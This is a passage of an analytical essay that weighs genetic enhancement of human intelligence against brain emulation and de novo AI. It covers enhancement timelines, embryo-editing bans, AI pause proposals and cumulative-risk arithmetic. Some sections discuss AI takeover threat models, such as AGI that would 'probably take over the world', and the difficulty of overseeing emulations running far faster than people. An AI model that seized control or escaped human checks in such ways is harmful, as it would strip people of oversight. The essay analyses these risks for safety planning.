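The point about a shared environment is weaker. kh concedes that climate change is a partial counterexample, and imagines enhanced people building a huge dome for themselves and letting the land outside become uninhabitable. Shared laws may protect ordinary people better. kh expects that a law that made it harder to manipulate an enhanced child's parents out of their property would also protect the Amish. But that protection would last only while the families of enhanced people needed it.

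### How gradual the change would be

Another commenter in the thread argues that enhancement would arrive slowly and visibly. Clinics have to advertise, and large investments attract attention. Some parents would only try to avoid disease while others would seek the highest IQ available, so society would contain people at every level of ability, with no clear gap between the enhanced and everyone else.

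The commenter estimates that clinics can currently make use of genetic effects that explain about 20% of the variation in IQ. Children chosen for the same genetic score would therefore still differ a great deal. Their standard deviation would be:

15 × √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 13.4 IQ points

The standard deviation of IQ among enhanced children would be only slightly less than the usual 15 points. If clinics raised the average by 30 points, about one enhanced child in eight would still have an IQ below 115, and about one ordinary person in six has an IQ above that. Because the two groups would overlap, ordinary experts could keep up with many of their enhanced colleagues.

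At seven standard deviations the overlap disappears, because nearly all the children would have IQs above 175. Society would then need people at every level in between to check those at the top. The commenter expects there to be such people, since older and weaker methods would spread while newer ones were still rare. There would not be if one group moved quickly to the strongest method and kept it from everyone else.

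### Power that people hand over

The finance director in the first section had one vote in nine on her company's board, so the other directors could outvote her. Suppose an enhanced director also has one vote, but four of her colleagues have learned that she is nearly always right and now vote as she does. She then controls five of the nine votes without having done anything illegal.

Her colleagues may be acting sensibly. If she is right on 95 questions out of 100 and they would be right on 70, they do better by following her. Even if she deliberately misled them on another five, they would still be right on 90. But she can choose which five, and one of them might be whether to put her in charge of the company.

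Benson-Tilsen worries about this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a January 2026 post that lists ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase the danger from AI. He says that many items on the list do not match his own beliefs, though some give him real pause. One is that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, then make the same mistakes and criticise each other less, while society trusted them too much. Another is that ordinary people would find it harder to tell when an enhanced person was lying, mistaken or overconfident.

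His companion post on the benefits, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, depends on the same kind of trust. He hopes that today's AI researchers would find it hard to carry on if many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed than them said that AI was too dangerous to build. But people who defer to enhanced experts may also do so when the experts are wrong.

Intelligence may also be a poor guide to whose judgement deserves trust. A commenter on the January post observed that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are working to reduce the risk from AI. They concluded that good strategic judgement may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen called this question probably his most important uncertainty. In the post, he compares raising intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

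Voters can protect themselves by consulting several unconnected enhanced experts. If three experts each have a 5% chance of being wrong about a major decision, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in 8,000 times. If they all learned their views in the same close community, all three could be wrong nearly once in 20 times. An emulated expert could win the same trust as an enhanced one, and her owner could put a copy of her on every board in the country.

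### Who gets access

Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement depends on making it widely available. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that society usually works because a moral majority restrains the people who break its rules. A technology that makes everyone more capable strengthens that majority too. If only a few people have it, rule-breakers might take control of it and evade regulation, or those few might start to behave badly.

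A small enhanced minority could quickly become dominant. Suppose 1% of babies gain an average of 50 IQ points, with the same spread of 13.4 points. Out of a million births, 10,000 children are enhanced, and about 6,400 of them have IQs above 145. About 1,300 of the other 990,000 children also score above 145. If some jobs went strictly to people with IQs above 145, enhanced people would fill about five in six of them, even if every employer treated all applicants alike.

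If the 10,000 come from a cross-section of families, this is unequal but not obviously dangerous. But if they are all children of one country's ruling class, outsiders could no longer get into the civil service through its exams, as they once did.

Benson-Tilsen, who made the case for gradual change, thinks wide access is achievable. He expects that strong methods could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo, and suggests open research, no monopolies and government vouchers. Parents could spend the vouchers on whatever they chose, because a state that paid only for particular traits would be practising eugenics.

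Not everyone expects governments to cooperate. Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT (2026), made his case to the effective altruism movement in *New cause area*. In the comments, a user called titotal objected that inventors have little control over a technology once it exists, and that the decisions pass to voters in democracies and to a few bad people in dictatorships. If Bulgarians adopted enhancement and Romanians banned it, titotal expects that Bulgarians would come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly.

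Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would be too varied to form a distinct group, and that he wants a liberal, diverse democracy to develop the technology first. The point about variety holds for modest gains inside one country. It is weaker when a border separates the people who use the technology from those who do not, because each side can then identify the other by nationality.

### He Jiankui and the bans

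Current law restricts access to enhancement rather than widening it. In the best-known case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used forged ethics documents, recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and edited their embryos to make the children resistant to the virus. Several American scientists knew about the plan or the pregnancy beforehand, but none of them made it public. The work became public in November 2018, after twins had been born, and a third child was born in 2019.

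The case is evidence against the claim that people would notice enhancement in time, at least when only a few families are involved. A programme with thousands of children would be much harder to hide.

In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, because China's criminal code did not yet mention gene-edited babies. Since March 2021, anyone there who implants an edited embryo can go to prison for up to seven years. In the United States, a clause that Congress renews in each yearly budget stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A future Congress could end the ban by leaving the clause out.

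A 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from genetically modified embryos and none expressly permitted them. In May 2025, professional and industry bodies for gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. But some companies have begun to prepare for a change in the law. One American startup is testing its editing tools on cells in dishes.

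Britain shows how slowly a cautious state can introduce genetic technology. It bans clinics from editing the DNA in an embryo's nucleus, but in 2015 Parliament allowed them to replace faulty mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Ten years later, doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. Regulators could follow each of those children individually, which would be impossible if ten million were born every year.

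Bans also affect who uses a technology first. Benson-Tilsen warns in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that people who go ahead despite strong reasons for caution may be unusually reckless or unscrupulous, and may pass those attitudes on to their children. Governments that ignore international pressure over enhancement might also ignore rules about AI. In the comments, he guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop strong enhancement methods within five to ten years. A commenter suggested spending it in a country small enough to leave such a large investor alone, such as Singapore or Costa Rica.

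Many individual billionaires could afford that. If the large democracies kept their bans while one small country allowed the work, the first customers would be people rich enough to travel and willing to ignore the law at home. Lifting the bans would widen access, but the public may not support that. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that 45% of people support using this kind of technology to prevent disease and only 30% support using it to raise intelligence.

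### A state that raises its own elite

A dictatorship does not need public support, so it could forbid private clinics, enhance a few thousand children and train them as officers, engineers and censors. Benson-Tilsen lists the related danger that a regime which forces enhancement on people may also force them to work on AI. Enhanced censors would weaken the other checks for everybody else, because they would be better at noticing opposition before it could organise.

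The ruler would also want these children to be obedient. A commenter on kh's note lists such state misuse as a reason for caution about selecting for personality traits. These traits are harder to measure than IQ, and their genetics may be more complex. A programme that selected only for intelligence would produce very able people without making them any more loyal.

Strict schooling might not make up for this. Millidge observes that children often recognise propaganda and learn the opposite of what their teachers intend. He counts this as a danger of enhancement, because nobody can reliably give enhanced people good values. But a dictator would have just as much trouble giving them bad ones, and cleverer pupils would probably recognise the propaganda sooner.

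A dictator who started such a programme at sixty would be about eighty before he knew whether the first graduates would obey him, whereas he could test an emulated officer before copying her. A ruling party could wait longer than a single dictator, but its leaders would have to give their most sensitive jobs to people cleverer than themselves who had their own reasons to want power.

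## What the slow route requires of everyone else

A dictator has good reason to find enhancement too slow if he must wait until he is eighty to learn whether his enhanced officers will obey him. For everyone else the delay is useful because it gives parliaments time to pass laws and police forces time to recruit. But the delay helps only if nothing faster arrives first. A country might write excellent laws for enhanced adults who will turn twenty in 2065, only for a company abroad to build an AI far beyond human ability in 2035. People who choose enhancement because it is easy to govern are therefore asking everyone else to hold back de novo AI, and probably emulation, for decades.

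### Forty to fifty years

Millidge expects it to take 15 to 30 years before clinics can use the technology on a large scale. A new AI model can reach its users within days, but a biotechnology breakthrough often takes years or decades to reach patients. The children then need at least 20 years to grow up, since even most of history's geniuses made their first major contributions in their twenties. They would also need time to solve the problems that people wanted them for. Millidge estimates that the whole process would take roughly 40 to 50 years, ending between 2066 and 2076. This is slightly optimistic, because 30 years of development and 20 years of growing up already add up to 50 years before the new adults have solved anything.

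A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* also guessed about 50 years, for a different reason. Doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before altering the next more strongly, so even a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points might take two generations. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers can skip this test, because the billions of people already alive show which genes go with higher intelligence. That is reasonable for modest gains, but much less so for a gain of seven standard deviations, because there is nobody like that to study. Even if a well-funded programme took only five to ten years, as he guesses, the first enhanced adults would not appear until the 2050s.

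Enhancing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen doubts it would be quicker overall, because nobody knows of a method likely to work. Each trial on an adult brain would take months or years and yield one data point, and adult brains have lost much of the flexibility that helps a child's brain adjust. He says he would probably join a project to enhance adults if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without one he expects the research to take decades.

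### If AI comes first

In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming too soon for reprogenetics, the technology for choosing or changing the genes of future children. He concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards.

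He does not think anyone should be confident that it will come that soon. Today's AI systems are good mainly at tasks where they can copy many human examples, and they need far more examples than a person does. He has heard no convincing case that researchers already have the ideas needed for AGI. AI now writes much of the code used in AI research, but he thinks a shortage of code never held back the most important research.

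His other argument is arithmetical. Assume that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, and that it kills everyone unless enhanced people have already made the world safe. If they do so in year 40 instead of year 50, the chance of extinction falls by:

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5%

At 10% a year, the same ten-year gain is worth about 1%, which Benson-Tilsen still considers very valuable.

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived by year 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At 10% a year, it is 1.5%. Even at the lower rate, enhancement would probably come too late. The small chance that it comes in time may justify spending some money on it, since few people work on it now, but enhancement could not be the main plan unless somebody also stopped AI.

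Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause on AI is a top priority, and he wants enhancement because people need something to wait for during a pause. If the pause lasts 35 years and the enhancement plan takes 40, extending the pause by five years helps as much as speeding up the plan by five.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, are blunter. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls enhancement "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, they argue, so the AI companies would have to shut down first.

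### Six weeks and fourteen years

The pauses AI companies have accepted so far are much shorter. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Raising one child to the age of twenty takes more than 170 times as long as six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its security in January. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become.

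Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

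In July the same group had proposed a verified agreement between them that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even that delay would be too short for enhancement. In Benson-Tilsen's best case, the technology would be ready in five years and the oldest enhanced children would be about eight in 2040. On Millidge's schedule, the clinics would not have opened by then.

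A fourteen-year delay is also unlikely. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (November 2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that they also might not.

### Emulation would have to wait too

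A ban that covers only de novo AI might push researchers towards emulation. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, AI catastrophes in the 2030s lead to a pause, after which people become optimistic about emulating brains. Some people in the story find this reassuring because humanity has mostly managed to raise human brains without catastrophe. A real ban would also free many engineers and data centres for projects that were still legal, such as emulation.

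Emulation could arrive at about the same time as the enhanced generation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives it about a 50% chance by 2064, an estimate it credits to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Millidge's enhanced people would finish their work between 2066 and 2076, so on that estimate emulation would more likely than not come first. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* were less hopeful about emulation, partly because large projects such as the Human Brain Project had missed their goals, but they also thought AI could speed it up. The enhancement route therefore probably needs limits on emulation research as well, before any state has to enforce limits on running emulations.

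Millidge also points out that before people put an enhanced generation in charge of anything important, they would want better neuroscience to detect dangerous plans and perhaps correct them. But neuroscience that advanced would come close to uploading, and anyone who understood all the brain's algorithms could write them directly into an AI. Enhancement depends on everyone else waiting to build AGI, and the tools that would make enhanced humans as controllable as software could end that wait. Millidge concludes that enhancement makes sense and arrives before AGI in only a surprisingly narrow range of futures.

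### Adding up the risk

When the risk is the same every year, the total is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years

If a slow route lasts 50 years, with a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a secret AI project, its total risk is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If badly governed emulations on a fast route bring a 10% risk each year but make the world safe after two years, the total risk is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. The slow route is then slightly more dangerous overall, even though its annual risk is one-twentieth as high.

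These figures are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result:

| Assumption | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22% | 19% |
| The slow route takes 40 years | 18% | 19% |
| Waiting carries a risk of 0.1% a year | 5% | 19% |
| The fast route takes three years | 22% | 27% |
| After the fast route, the 0.5% yearly risk continues for the other 48 years | 22% | 36% |
| Building AI at the end adds a 5% risk for enhanced people and 20% for emulations | 26% | 35% |
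| Building AI at the end adds a 20% risk for enhanced people and 5% for emulations | 38% | 23% |

At a risk of 0.5% a year, the two routes are equally dangerous if the slow one takes 42 years, which is within Millidge's range. The fast route also has an advantage only if we generously assume that two years of emulation would end the danger of nuclear war and every other existing danger. If emulations came into existence but the old dangers continued, the fast route would be clearly worse.

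How easy enhanced people are to govern affects surprisingly little of the slow route's total risk. On Millidge's schedule, there would be no enhanced adults for at least 35 years, and by then the cumulative risk would already have reached 16%. That risk comes from ordinary people, so good laws for enhanced people cannot reduce it.

Forecasters separate the continuing risk of waiting from the one-off risk of a dangerous change. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes that Bostrom calls the one-off kind "step risk" and the philosopher Toby Ord calls it "transition risk". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites Binder's rule that another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than that year's background risk. If the chance is 80% and the background risk is 0.5%, the year has to raise the chance above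 80.4%.

Bostrom and Binder are writing about when to launch AI, but the rule applies to any plan that delays a dangerous step. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the world has a 78% chance of surviving a 50-year wait. If it now has a 60% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, enhanced people would have to raise that chance above 77% to make up for the wait. If the chance is now 10%, they would have to raise it to about 13%. If it is already above 78%, even perfect safety in 50 years would not be enough. Much of the disagreement about enhancement is therefore about how dangerous AI is now, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that enhanced humans were easy to govern.

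It also matters whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who are alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if a superintelligence cures ageing. Launching one immediately would then lengthen their expected lives as long as the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which allows a risk of up to 97%. When he adds gradual progress in safety, the best delay is usually less than ten years. A 50-year wait would outlast the average person now alive, and at the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day about three billion people would die during it. But he leaves future generations out of this calculation. In 2003 he had argued that when they count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

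### What enhanced researchers might build

Once the enhanced children grow up, slowness gives much less protection. An enhanced engineer thinks at an ordinary speed, but she could build an emulation or an AI that thinks faster.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* divides AI research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research means trying ideas that already work on a huge scale, which requires data centres that inspectors can look for. Blue research is the search for new ideas, which people can do by talking to each other and using ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhanced people might speed up Blue research most, because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money. They might help regulation much less, because it depends on patient explanation and on how long legislators, most of whom would be older and unenhanced, take to absorb a warning.

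A ban that relies on counting chips could fail as new ideas reduce the number of chips a dangerous AI needs. If it needs 100,000 now and that number halves every year, it would need about 100 after ten years. A small company could own that many without attracting notice.

The post's list of possible harms also includes reasons why extra intelligence might help AI safety research less than research on making AI more powerful. Engineers can test a more powerful AI immediately, whereas many safety problems may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet. Safety research may also be harder to divide among many people, because each must first understand most of the known obstacles.

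His companion post, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, uses what Bostrom called the reversal test. Anyone who thinks that cleverer people would make AI more dangerous should say whether less clever people would make it safer, and if not, why today's level happens to be best. One possible answer, given in part 2, is that existing laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them.

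Enhanced people might also remove some of the reasons for building AI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that if many more very clever people were making rapid progress in medicine and technology, there would be less excuse for risking extinction to get the same benefits from AI. This argument could persuade a government that wants cures, but a company that wants to sell AI would still have a motive to build it.

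### Emulation as a stepping stone

Salamon made much the same argument about emulation in her 2011 talk. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster, so a world with emulations would end up with AGI unless research somehow stopped for good.

She did not think the present world was stable either. She named four outcomes that might last: totalitarianism, human extinction, an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) that people control, and one that they fail to control. She judged a period with emulations by whether it would make the good outcomes more likely, and she thought it probably would. One of her reasons was that researchers could test emulations repeatedly from the same starting state and then give them carefully limited roles. Shulman's hope that superorganisms could keep agreements supports the same conclusion.

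On this view, emulation and enhancement are both ways to prepare for AI, and the better one is whichever leaves people more ready. Emulated researchers might have thousands of subjective years to think, but human supervisors could not follow their work. Courts and colleagues could keep up with enhanced researchers, who would have only decades. If AI safety mainly needs long thought, emulation is the better preparation, provided that somebody can trust the emulated researchers.

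Salamon was least sure that emulation could come first. The advances that emulation needs would all help engineers build brain-like AI too. She also mentioned that a partly controlled AI might help create emulations, which would then design a more advanced AI. That sequence looks more plausible in 2026 than when she spoke, because AI has advanced much further than emulation.

### Half an emulation

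Benson-Tilsen believes that emulation would amplify intelligence. In the *FAQ* he sets it aside mainly because he considers it very dangerous, but also because he expects it to take longer than reprogenetics.

The danger of partial success, which his overview raised, arises because a laboratory will probably learn to copy some of the brain's methods, such as how a patch of cortex learns from a few examples, long before it can copy a whole person. An AI company could use such a method immediately, without copying the rest of the brain, including the parts that make someone care about other people.

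Shortcuts could make this worse. If the laboratory cannot measure how some neurons change over several days, it may train an artificial network to fill the gap. The result might work well but behave less and less like the donor as it learns. An emulation without the ability to learn would avoid exposing the brain's learning methods, but it could not do years of research. The laboratory could try to keep everything secret until it had a complete emulation, but a project that large would employ many people over many years, and some would leave for other jobs.

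The main reply is Koene and Sandberg's view that emulation need not reveal the brain's algorithms. This is most convincing for wiring maps, which record connections without explaining them, and less so for the models of learning that a useful emulation also needs. How much the leaks would matter depends on what AI developers still lack. If they can reach AGI without help from neuroscience, emulation research adds little danger, but it is also unlikely to finish first.

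Enhancement has an advantage that doesn't depend on courts or elections. A half-finished reprogenetics programme produces embryo tests, infertility treatments and perhaps healthier children, but it gives AI companies nothing they can use until the first enhanced researchers grow up.

### Other rankings

Millidge would rather work on making AI safe than wait for enhancement. He thinks the case for enhancement depends on the idea that only a biological brain can hold human values. He doubts this because the morals that people most want to pass on are largely cultural, and people teach them through language, which language models already handle well. He does grant enhancement one advantage, which is that researchers would have decades to prepare, then another 10 to 20 years' warning once the first children were born.

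His comparison is with AI, but his point about culture also weakens one argument for emulation. If a machine can learn good values from language, there is less need to copy them from a decent person's brain. But a machine could know what people value without caring about it, while a faithful emulation of a decent person would also care.

Yudkowsky and Soares put an AI shutdown first and present enhancement as the most promising of several things to try afterwards. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that people may reasonably fear a power grab by the enhanced researchers. It proposes starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. The site also asks readers who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway.

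Some people who want an indefinite ban on AI prefer emulation to de novo AI but still do not trust it. Even a kind person, emulated and given enormous power, might eventually make a fatal mistake. An emulation running at a million times human speed would live through a million subjective years in one calendar year. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million per subjective year, the chance of at least one in that calendar year would be about 63%. This calculation assumes that the emulation never becomes more careful and that nobody checks its work.
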